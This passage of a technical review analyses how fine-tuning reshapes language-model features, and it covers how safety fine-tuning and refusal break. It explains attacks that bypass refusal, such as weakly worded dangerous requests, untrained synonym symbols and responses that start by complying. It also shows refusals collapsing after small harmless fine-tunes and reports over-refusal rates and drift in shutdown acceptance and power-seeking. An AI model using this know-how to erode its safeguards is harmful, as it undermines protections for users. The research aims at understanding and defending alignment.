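- A classifier based on the fixed kernel performed at least 90% as well as the fine-tuned model.
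- The linear approximation achieved at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The kernel's entries changed, on average, by less than twice their original size.

Eight of the 14 tasks met these conditions consistently. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand. The third is very loose, since an entry could more than double and still count as fixed.

The gap between the kernel classifier and fine-tuning depended on how the task was worded. Film reviews are usually classified by adding a new output layer to the model. Malladi and colleagues instead appended "It was" and a hidden word to each review, then compared the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible". This turns the task into word prediction, as in pretraining. They tested six tasks with and without such a prompt. Without it, the kernel classifier scored up to 16 points below fine-tuning on tasks where the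 gap was only 3 points with the prompt.

This comparison supports the common hypothesis, because the reviews and labels stay the same while the format becomes more like the pretraining data. A badly initialised output layer is unlikely to explain the gap, since Malladi and colleagues first trained that layer on frozen features. But the gap reflects how well the starting gradients can be used to solve the task, and doesn't measure how far fine-tuning moved the features.

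Malladi and colleagues' theory makes a similar prediction. They prove that fine-tuning follows a fixed kernel if the model's starting error on the task vanishes as the network becomes infinitely wide. In practice, starting accuracy was a poor guide to whether the kernel would work. It failed on two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, although the pretrained model already did much better than chance on them. It worked on two similar tasks where the model started near chance. After seeing these results, they suggested that awkward prompts had caused the failures.

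### Reinforcement learning on unevenly distributed digits

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning usually stays in the lazy regime and that supervised fine-tuning often does not. They began with a small network that classified handwritten digits. In pretraining, the i-th most common digit's share of the images was proportional to i^(−β). At β = 1.2, the value used in their main comparison, the most common digit made up 41% of the images and the rarest 2.6%.

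The network was then trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers and favours those with above-average rewards. The reward was 1 for the right digit and 0 otherwise. The training images were mostly common digits, mostly rare digits or an even mix.

Their main measure was coverage, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, then

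Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Coverage can fall while accuracy rises. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 26% to 45%, but average Pass@128 falls from 96% to 56%.

In the pretrained network, coverage fell after training on common digits or an even mix. Training on rare digits raised coverage at first, but it fell later as the network forgot the common digits. Networks that started from random weights did not lose coverage. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss to "primacy bias", a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first.

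More uneven pretraining made the rare digits slower to learn, and reinforcement learning then changed fewer weights. This seems to contradict the common hypothesis, because more uneven pretraining data are further from the rare digits, but a lack of rewards could also explain it. A network that almost never guesses a rare digit is almost never rewarded for it, so it has little to learn from, whatever the state of its features. Supervised training on the same images would have distinguished between these explanations, but Nguyen and colleagues used only GRPO after pretraining.

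### Linear approximations of reasoning models

Nguyen and colleagues then examined public reasoning models. For each one, they built a linear approximation around the model it was fine-tuned from and measured the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the approximation's. The table shows this divergence and the share of weights that fine-tuning left exactly unchanged. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

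| Fine-tuned model | Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged | KL gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised, on maths and code | 69.5% | 17.95 |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Supervised, on mixed data | 2.8% | 12.73 |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO, on code | 45.5% | 0.125 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO, on maths | 53.8% | 0.06 |
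| Polaris-4B-Preview | Qwen3-4B | DAPO, on maths | 79.3% | 0.052 |
| GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO, on maths | 79.9% | 0.042 |

If the figures are in the usual units (nats per token), the linear approximations of the two supervised models are worse than one that gives every token the same probability. Qwen models choose among about 152,000 tokens, so the gap for that uniform approximation would be at most ln 152,000, or 11.9. Supervised training had moved these models well beyond the range where a linear approximation works.

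The small gaps after reinforcement learning are harder to interpret, because a model that had not changed would have a gap of zero. Malladi and colleagues avoided this problem by asking how much of the improvement the linear approximation could achieve, which Nguyen and colleagues did not report. The gap also grows quickly as the weights move further. For modest changes, the error in the model's raw output scores grows with the square of the distance moved, and the KL divergence grows with the square of that error. Moving the weights three times as far can therefore make the gap 81 times as large, even if both training methods change the network in the same way.

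Nguyen and colleagues also report that the linear approximation's token probabilities correlate closely with the fine-tuned model's after reinforcement learning but hardly at all after supervised fine-tuning. This comparison has the same weakness, since a model that fine-tuning left unchanged would show a perfect correlation.

Their measurements of activations provide more direct evidence about features. They found the main directions of each layer's activations before and after fine-tuning, then measured the average angle between the two subspaces these directions span. The angles were consistently small after reinforcement learning and much larger after supervised fine-tuning.

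A small angle between subspaces does not rule out repurposing. When the anger direction rotates by 37 degrees in the help desk network, the activations still fill the same plane, so the angle between the subspaces is zero. Nguyen and colleagues' second measure, the relative change in the strength of the main directions, would detect this rotation, with a value of 0.32. This measure was also lower after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, which is stronger evidence than the angles alone that reinforcement learning changes features less.

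### Other differences between the runs

The supervised and reinforcement learning runs differ in more than their training method. Only one starting model in the table, Qwen3-8B-Base, appears with both methods, but its supervised data included code while its reinforcement learning data did not. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how long any of these public models trained.

Two of the reinforcement learning runs started from DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which one of the supervised runs had produced. Supervised training had already taught this model to write long chains of reasoning, so reinforcement learning had less to change. Running the two stages in the opposite order might have produced a very different comparison.

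The number of unchanged weights doesn't cleanly separate supervised fine-tuning from reinforcement learning either. The supervised Klear model kept 69.5% of its weights unchanged, more than DeepScaleR or DeepCoder, yet it has the largest gap in the table. Changing fewer weights therefore does not guarantee that a model stays closer to its linear approximation.

Sparse updates may not be a property of reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) traced the sparsity in its own runs to rounding. The runs used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, and many smaller changes were lost. When the training was repeated in a 32-bit format, the models performed the same but the updates were no longer sparse.

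A model fine-tuned with supervision can also stay much closer to a linear approximation than these two models did. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA and measured the same kind of gap. Without their penalty on moving the weights, the gap was 0.21 for judging grammaticality and 0.54 for judging sentiment. The strongest penalty reduced the gaps to 0.11 and 0.32, but also lowered accuracy by about 5 and 2 points.

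These figures are not directly comparable with those for reasoning models, because each task has only two possible answers. A classifier that is certain of every answer has a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, from a coin toss, so a gap of 0.54 is large. Even so, together with the eight tasks of Malladi and colleagues, the results show that supervised fine-tuning is not always far from linear. Small classification tasks with few examples may require less change than learning to write long solutions.

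### Crosscoders trained on the same problems

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) removed some of these differences by training their own models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with each method, using one pass through the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Supervised training used only the correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. GRPO trained the model on its own attempts, which were checked only against the final answers.

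Both methods improved mathematics, but their effects elsewhere differed. The table shows accuracy on mathematics, everyday reasoning and science questions.

| Model | MATH-500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0% | 20.1% | 78.5% |
| After supervised training | 68.4% | 19.6% | 51.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 77.0% | 50.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 77.6% | 86.9% |
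| After supervised training | 69.2% | 30.1% | 79.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 76.1% | 90.7% |

Shi and colleagues then used crosscoders to compare each fine-tuned model with its starting model. Most features had directions of similar length in both models under either training method. Compared with reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning produced many more features that seemed to belong to only one of the two models. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once gave the same result.

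The learning rate is a serious confounder here, because it was fifty times higher for supervised training (5×10⁻⁵) than for reinforcement learning (10⁻⁶). In Jain and colleagues' sorting experiment, the learning rate alone determined whether the model kept its old computation.

The crosscoders may also exaggerate the difference between the two training methods. Shi and colleagues used the original penalty on the lengths of the directions, and Minder and colleagues showed that this penalty can make a weakened feature look absent. If supervised training changed the strength of old features more than reinforcement learning did, this error would occur more often in the supervised models, and some of their apparently new features would be old ones whose strength had changed.

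Shi and colleagues also followed the 50 most model-specific features through training. In the supervised model, many of these features appeared early and stayed in the top 50. Under reinforcement learning, the top 50 changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next until late in training. They conclude that reinforcement learning keeps exploring new features. But they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and warn elsewhere that features from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable. The turnover could also be noise, because few features in the reinforcement learning model were specific enough to rank reliably.

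### Forgetting depends on whose answers the model learns

Shenfeld and colleagues avoided the difference in learning rates by training dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with rates from 10⁻⁵ to 9×10⁻⁵ for supervised training and from 10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁵ for GRPO. When they compared the best trade-offs each method achieved, reinforcement learning preserved performance on unrelated tests far better at the same accuracy on the new task. The same was true of a robot controller that learned to pick up a can.

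Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause in a small network pretrained on images of digits and clothing. In pretraining, the label for each digit image was a random digit of the same parity, so the network learned to distinguish even digits from odd ones but not to tell digits of the same parity apart. Fine-tuning continued this task on digits alone, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could solve the task in many ways. GRPO rewarded any correct answer, while one supervised data set labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. They measured forgetting on the clothing images.

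The KL divergence between the old and new models' answers on the fine-tuning task was the best predictor of forgetting. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods, while changes in activations explained at most 55% and changes in weights at most 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

The digits could be labelled in more than one way that was always correct. Supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the correct labelling closest to the pretrained network's own answers. Supervised training on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting as reinforcement learning did.

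The crucial factor was therefore where the training answers came from. Results from two further methods on the science questions support this. One trained the model only on its own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, and behaved like GRPO. The other used answers from outside models, penalised wrong ones, and behaved like ordinary supervised training.

This suggests that much of the difference between the methods comes from the distance between the answers a model learns and the answers it would already give, rather than the distance between the pretraining and fine-tuning data. Two data sets with the same questions can differ greatly in how far their answers are from the model's own.

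Features also changed less under reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues took models with similar accuracy on the new task and measured how similar their features were to the starting model's on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a variant of CKA that considers only each paragraph's nearest neighbours. Similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training. They do not report this measurement for a supervised model trained on answers from reinforcement learning. If its similarity were also close to 0.94, the choice of training answers would explain the change in features as well as the forgetting.

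Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, reinforcement learning finds the solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model among those that are always correct. The proof assumes that the set of possible models has a mathematically convenient form, which is generally not true of neural networks. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't explain why changing a model's answers on one task should damage its performance on others.

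Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented places suggests that this KL divergence can't fully explain forgetting. Their model learned equally arbitrary facts about city-like names and random identifiers, so its answers on the new task presumably changed by similar amounts. But it forgot far more after learning the city-like names, because their representations overlapped with those of real cities.

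### Easy problems, hard problems and new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using old ones, and Nguyen and colleagues summarise both sides. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can reduce the number of problems a model can solve when given many attempts, which suggests it sharpens existing abilities. *ProRL*, by Liu and colleagues, reports that longer training increases this number on artificial reasoning tasks. *RL Grokking Recipe*, by Sun and colleagues, reports that models can develop new strategies on extremely hard tasks.

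Nguyen and colleagues try to reconcile these findings by separating easy problems from hard ones. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, discarded those it still never solved, and grouped the rest by its accuracy on them after training. They then trained a separate model on each group. Accuracy improved clearly on the easy groups and hardly at all on the hard ones.

They attribute this to the lazy regime, in which the model has to rely on features that don't suit the hard problems. But part of the result follows from the sorting, since a problem could end up in a hard group because the first round of training had failed to improve it. GRPO also provides no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. With this experiment's 16 answers per problem, if the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups for that problem will contain no correct answer.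 So slow progress on hard problems is expected even if the features are suitable.

Training on hard problems still affected coverage differently. The table shows Pass@128 on three sets of math problems, including results from a repeat with a Llama model.

| Model and training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All problems | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
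| Easy problems | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard problems | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before | 61.0% | 51.4% | 91.3% |
| All problems | 50.4% | 51.0% | 83.4% |
| Hard problems | 57.8% | 51.6% | 89.1% |

Training on hard problems preserved coverage better than training on all problems, but it seldom increased coverage much. The gain on MATH-500 was one problem out of 500, and the Llama model lost coverage on two of the three tests. Nguyen and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

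Extending training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps lowered the Qwen model's overall coverage because the model forgot easier problems. Coverage kept rising on problems it had never solved before training. Some of that increase would occur without any training. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem fails 128 times in a row about half the time, and might well succeed in the next 128 attempts. Chance can't explain the whole increase, though, because training on all the problems produced a smaller gain on the same unsolved ones.

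Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can add abilities, but that forgetting hides the gains in areas such as mathematics, where the model already solves many problems. The model has less to forget in unfamiliar areas. This would reconcile the two sides, and it fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that training just beyond a model's existing range helped it solve longer problems.

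However, a model can gain new abilities without new features. A problem that a model solves once in 100,000 attempts has a Pass@128 of 0.13% and looks unsolvable. If training raises the success rate to 1%, Pass@128 rises to 72%. Reweighting could produce this increase by making an unlikely sequence of familiar steps more likely.

Shi and colleagues tested whether features a model already had before reinforcement learning could be enough to explain its improvement. They collected five sets of questions outside mathematics that a model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning, then identified the features that were more active in the trained model across all five. They found 50 such features in one model and 16 in the other. Switching these features off in the trained models made 14% to 46% of the answers wrong again, and amplifying them in the starting models corrected 13% to 56%.

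They take this as evidence that the starting models already had the necessary knowledge. But they report no comparison with random features, and almost any disturbance will change some answers on a multiple-choice test. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, amplification corrected 28% and 33% of the selected errors, while guessing at random would have corrected about half.

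There is also some evidence of larger changes during long training. As Nguyen and colleagues continued to train on hard problems, the linear approximation began to fail. It may have failed because the model was starting to learn new features, or simply because the weights had moved further. The researchers did not identify which features had changed.

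## What safety fine-tuning changes and how long it lasts

After pretraining, developers usually teach a language model to refuse dangerous requests, using far less data than pretraining did. If this safety fine-tuning keeps the model's existing features and changes only when the model uses them, the dangerous abilities remain, and later training on something else may bring them out again. Three different distances between data sets could matter at different points in this process, and they are easy to confuse.

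### Three distances

- **Safety–pretraining distance** is how far the safety examples are from the pretraining data. Under the common hypothesis, it determines how much safety fine-tuning has to change inside the model.
- **Task–pretraining distance** is how far a later fine-tuning task is from the pretraining data. Under the same hypothesis, it determines how much the later task changes the model's features.
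- **Task–safety distance** is how far the later task is from the safety data. It may determine whether those changes affect refusals.

When a model is trained on pretraining data, then safety data, then a later task, the distance between any two of these datasets is a poor guide to the other distances. Suppose 98% of the pretraining texts are web pages, 1% are dangerous requests and 1% are harmless requests, while the safety data contain equal numbers of dangerous and harmless requests. The KL divergence of the safety data from the pretraining data is then ln 50, or 3.9. If the later task consists of harmless requests, its divergence is 4.6 from the pretraining data but only 0.7 from the safety data. If it consists of web pages, its divergence is 0.02 from the pretraining data and infinite from the safety data.

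### A small change that acts on unsafe requests

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, examined what safety fine-tuning adds to a small transformer. Their inputs imitate requests that combine a task, such as "design", with an object, such as "bike" or "bomb". The combination determines whether a request is safe, since designing a bike and describing the history of bombs are both harmless but designing a bomb is not. They trained the model to carry out safe requests and answer unsafe ones with a "null" token, using supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and unlearning, which makes unwanted answers less likely.

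In a feed-forward layer with weights W, the change ΔW from safety fine-tuning had a strong effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. The output of ΔW lay mostly in directions that W could not produce. As a result, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters.

For example, suppose the layer receives (1, 0) for the bike request and (1, 1) for the bomb request, where the second number represents danger. Before safety fine-tuning, the layer passes on only the first number, so its output is (1, 0) in both cases. If ΔW adds twice the second number to the second output, the bomb request gives (1, 2) and the bike request still gives (1, 0). Later layers can use this difference to refuse the bomb request. The danger feature already existed and safety fine-tuning only gave it a new effect, so the change is reweighting. But if a dangerous request is worded so that its second number is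 only 0.1, the output is (1, 0.2), which is close to the output for the bike request.

The attacks that succeeded against the small transformer looked like this, and ΔW hardly affected them. That is partly a selection effect, because Jain, Lubana and colleagues analysed only successful attacks. Scaling up ΔW is a better test of its role, and doing so made the supervised fine-tuned model more resistant to attacks without harming its performance on safe inputs.

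Comparing the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B showed similar patterns. But chat training teaches much besides refusal, so the weight changes in those models do not come only from safety training.

Their experiments also illustrate how safety fine-tuning can fail on inputs that pretraining covered but the safety data did not. Safety datasets are usually smaller and less varied than pretraining datasets, and often mostly in English, although the model can read other languages. To imitate this, they taught the transformer pairs of task symbols with the same meaning but used only one symbol of each pair in safety fine-tuning. Unsafe requests that used the other symbol were among the more successful attacks. Similarly, in the counting models that learned a wrapper for one token, other tokens with the same meaning bypassed the wrapper.

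### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that safety training mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of a response. Its predictions for later tokens resemble the base model's, so a response that has begun to comply with a harmful request will often continue.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the KL divergence between the predictions of aligned and base Llama models with 8 billion weights. On harmful prompts, it fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. They attribute the drop to a weaker training signal at later positions. Early positions receive gradients from many prediction errors because every later token depends on them.

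A simpler explanation is that the base model can already finish a refusal once it has started. When a model trains on a token to which it gives probability p, the gradient for that token's score is 1 − p. If the base model gives a refusal's opening word a probability of 2% after a dangerous request, the gradient is 0.98. Once the response reads "I cannot help with", the base model may give the next word a probability of 95%, and the gradient is only 0.05. Ordinary refusal examples also never contain a response that starts by complying, so they provide no training signal for that situation. On this account, safety training is again reweighting, because it has to change only the choice of opening.

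Bach and colleagues tested their account by penalising tokens that the base model preferred more than the aligned model did. The success rate of one kind of attack fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most benchmark scores barely changed, but the score on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, fell from 53.3 to 48.6. The penalised tokens were mostly punctuation, line breaks and other formatting, and the penalty raised the divergence from the base model to between 6 and 10 at every position. The penalty may therefore have worked by pushing the whole response away from the base model, whether or not those tokens had caused the weakness.

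Safety training can go deeper than this. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged DPO suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 9.0 with staged DPO and 3.3 with standard DPO.

A model can also retain internal information about harm after its output stops reflecting it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn at different points in a harmful response. A linear probe on those tokens can distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones, and does so more easily the further into the response the tokens are inserted.

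### Refusal circuits under three training methods

If safety training is shallow mostly because of how developers train, different methods should produce different mechanisms. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse harmful requests, using three methods. These were ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with written reasoning added before each answer, and ORPO, which learns from preferred and rejected answers like DPO but needs no reference model. The table shows what share of 420 harmful prompts, many of them disguised, succeeded, and what share of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts the models refused.

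| Model | Training | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | With reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Supervised | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | With reasoning | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | With reasoning | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 3.8% | 32.0% |

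To compare the mechanisms, researchers computed a refusal direction for each fine-tuned model, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the direction was strongest in the middle layers after supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, but strengthened gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

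Activation patching showed differences in the circuits too. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after supervised fine-tuning was an attention head that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it was a feed-forward layer that promoted refusal, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several feed-forward layers. In Qwen, feed-forward layers had the largest effect under every method, so the circuits also depend on the architecture.

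Timing could explain some of the difference between reasoning and the other methods. If a model reasons before answering, the computation that determines whether it refuses may happen after its response begins, so measurements near the start could miss it. ORPO also used 11,179 prompts, while the other methods used 20,000. For 18 of 256 harmless prompts, the same ORPO model refused in one run but not in another.

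The study still complicates the claim that all safety training is shallow, because a refusal mechanism can be shallow either by acting only on the first tokens or by depending on only a few components. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem examined components and found that some training methods concentrate refusal in fewer of them than others. They did not fine-tune the models again afterwards, so nobody yet knows whether the more distributed circuits last longer.

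### Refusal after harmless fine-tuning

Refusal can fail after very little further training, even on harmless data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models that had answered almost no harmful requests. After 100 harmless examples, some models answered up to 85.7% of harmful requests, while a comparison model's accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

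The signal for refusal remained after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into scores for possible next words. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliant words rose earlier and higher. Starting the response with a fixed refusal phrase halved the rate of harmful answers without changing the weights, and training on a few safety examples restored refusal. These results are consistent with a model that still represents danger, but whose representation of it no longer leads to refusal.

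They trace the failure to the last layers using the empirical Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly small weight changes affect the probability of a fixed refusal response. In one part of the final layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for correct science answers. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves a fragile link between recognizing danger and refusing.

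The loss of refusals may have caused the rise in sensitivity, rather than the reverse, because the measure depends on how likely the refusal already is. By the 1 − p rule, the gradient is 0.01 for a refusal with a probability of 99% and 0.9 for one with a probability of 10%, which is 90 times larger. The Fisher matrix uses products of gradients, so it could grow 8,100-fold just because the model had stopped refusing. The science answers stayed likely, so their sensitivity would hardly change. This does not explain why the rise occurred only in the last layers, but it makes the size of the rise poor evidence about what caused the failure.

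Patching activations between the original and fine-tuned models has a similar problem. Guo and colleagues found that the final layer controls the switch between refusing and complying. But the activation after the final layer entirely determines the next word, so replacing it necessarily replaces the decision too. The earliest layer at which a patch begins to work would be better evidence of where fine-tuning changed the model.

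### Safety data that resemble the later task

The most direct experiments on the distance between safety data and later task data are in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025). The paper starts with 7,774 harmful prompts paired with safe responses. For each later task, it selects the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples whose representations are most similar to the task's, or the same number that are least similar. Llama-2 base models first train on one of these sets, learning to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then train on the later task. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers after the later task for the sets of 5,000 and for the full safety set.

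| Model and later task | Most similar safety data | Least similar safety data | All safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, general instructions | 44.7 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| 7B, summarising conversations | 39.0 | 35.7 | 29.7 |
| 13B, general instructions | 52.8 | 48.7 | 38.0 |
| 13B, summarising conversations | 80.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 |

The paper reports that dissimilar safety data reduced harmfulness by up to 10.33%, which is the difference in percentage points in the last row. Its tables also show a larger difference of 11.7 points, for a later task of harmful examples, and one case where dissimilar safety data did 2.7 points worse. On the two harmless tasks, the dissimilar set did better in all eight combinations of model, task and amount of safety data.

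The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size is uncertain. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of a third of a point, which suggests 300 test prompts, and with so few prompts chance alone could produce a difference of 5 points. The 13B models also differed in safety before any later training. Those with 5,000 similar safety examples gave unsafe answers to 16.7% of prompts on average, compared with 10.3% for those with dissimilar ones. This gap could account for more than half of the 10.33 points.

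However, the last column shows that the full safety set, which includes all the similar examples, protected the models better than either subset on both harmless tasks. Discarding the similar examples would probably have made these models less safe.

Interference between overlapping features, which Kaplan and colleagues found when a language model learned new facts, could explain why safety training protects less well when its data resemble the later task's data. If the later task's inputs share many features with the requests the model learned to refuse, training the model to answer those inputs will also make it more likely to answer those requests.

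However, resemblance explains only some of the damage. Guo and colleagues compared harmless examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with refusal, examples whose gradients conflicted little, and random examples. All three groups weakened refusal by similar amounts. For the 13B model in the table above, the choice between the two later tasks mattered more than the choice of safety data.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

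If safety depended on a separate set of directions in the weights, developers could protect it by keeping later updates from changing the weights along those directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights, then kept only the part of a later update that lay along them.

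These directions affected more than safety. Compared with random directions, they preserved more of the improvement from training on mathematics, but also more of the harm from training on unsafe answers. When Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, removing the safety directions from the update reduced both the mathematical gain and the harm.

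The largest model may be a partial exception. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the mixture raised mathematical accuracy from 0.74 to 0.81 and a harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale of 1 to 5. Keeping only the leading quarter of the directions from safety training gave an accuracy of 0.75 and a harmfulness score of 1.56, while keeping a random quarter gave the same accuracy but a harmfulness score of only 1.41. In this model, the leading directions seem to account for more of the harm than of the mathematical skill.

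They also compared the main directions of activations on harmful and useful prompts. The directions for two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics problems. They take this as evidence that harmful prompts have no separate region in activation space.

This is consistent with the studies that find a refusal direction, because two groups of activations can span the same subspace and still be easy to separate. Suppose useful prompts have the activations (1, −1) and (−1, −1), and harmful ones have (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Both groups span the whole plane, so their subspaces overlap completely, but the sign of the second number separates them. A model can therefore have a feature that clearly identifies harmful prompts even if no region of its weights or activations is used only for safety.

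The degree to which safety is separate from other abilities also varies between models. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem added the refusal direction to all the activations in some layers. At a moderate strength, this reduced Llama's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 35.5% to zero after supervised fine-tuning. Gemma's accuracy stayed between 53% and 55% at every strength they tested.

Even if separate safety directions exist, training that avoids them at the start can still drift towards them, as Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. Suppose a later task has the loss −a − ab, where a is movement in a direction useful for the task and b is movement in a direction that affects refusal. When a and b are both zero, changing b doesn't affect the loss, so training at first moves only a. But as a grows, increasing b also lowers the loss. After a short time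 t, a is about t and b is about t²/2. If the damage to refusal grows with b², it grows with t⁴, so training for twice as long does 16 times as much damage.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this for early training. The loss of safety they call inevitable depends on the task's loss function having a suitable interaction, like the ab term. They did not measure this interaction in real models because doing so would take too much computation. Their proof also assumes, for simplicity, that the model starts out perfectly safe.

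One paper calculated how far fine-tuning moved each model's weights along directions that affect safe responses. After full fine-tuning, this score was higher for most of the data sets that made two small models more harmful. The score failed for one group of instruction examples and for LoRA. Although the paper presents it as a way to assess risk in advance, it uses the weight changes from fine-tuning, so developers can calculate it before safety tests but only after training.

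Springer and colleagues also argue that dataset similarity predicts damage poorly. The safety-data experiments do not rule this out, since similarity could account for a few percentage points within one task while other properties of the data explain the larger differences between tasks.

### Drift beyond refusal

Developers want to preserve other behaviours besides refusal. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, further on mathematics or programming. They measured 15 aspects of alignment, including truthfulness, flattery, bias and willingness to accept shutdown.

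Supervised fine-tuning changed the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changed them by 1.53. With a threshold of 5 points, 18 of 60 combinations of model and measure counted as clearly changed after supervised fine-tuning, but only 3 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning improved scores about as often as it worsened them (28 against 30). Safety, factuality and attitudes to human control were among the areas that changed most.

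At its strongest setting, a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model's predictions reduced the average change on two of the models from 4.68 to 2.29 points. It reduced both good and bad changes. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' results on forgetting.

For seven behaviours, Elcock and colleagues also measured the distance between average activations on examples with and without the behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this distance for several of them, including refusal and power-seeking, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved it. Across checkpoints, changes in the distance correlated with changes in behaviour (absolute coefficients of 0.57 to 0.95). The distance could shrink because the feature became weaker (reweighting) or because it rotated in a way that brought the two groups closer together, so the measure can't identify repurposing.

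Some behaviours recovered during training while the activations kept moving away from their starting point. Flattery, for instance, worsened early in one run and later partly returned to its original level. A model that behaves similarly at the end of training may therefore not produce that behaviour in the same way.

The experiment compares training methods and, like the other studies of durability, doesn't measure how far its later tasks are from the pretraining data. How this distance affects safeguards is therefore largely unknown, even though the common hypothesis would treat it as the distance that matters in later fine-tuning.

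### The compression argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) attributes the fragility of safety training to the amount of data instead. Learning to predict text is equivalent to learning to compress it, because a language model can compress text by giving likely tokens short codes. A token with probability p needs −log₂ p bits, so one with a probability of 50% needs 1 bit and one with 1% needs about 6.6.

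The paper treats the model as a compressor with limited capacity for all its training data. Learning new data makes the model compress older data less well. In the paper's derivation, this loss is inversely proportional to the size of each older data set. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the safety data, performance on the safety data deteriorates about 10,000 times as fast as performance on the pretraining data. The paper compares this to two springs connected end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one further.

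Its experiments agree with the general prediction. When fine-tuned further, aligned models moved quickly back towards their pretrained behaviour and then changed more slowly. This tendency was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining data.

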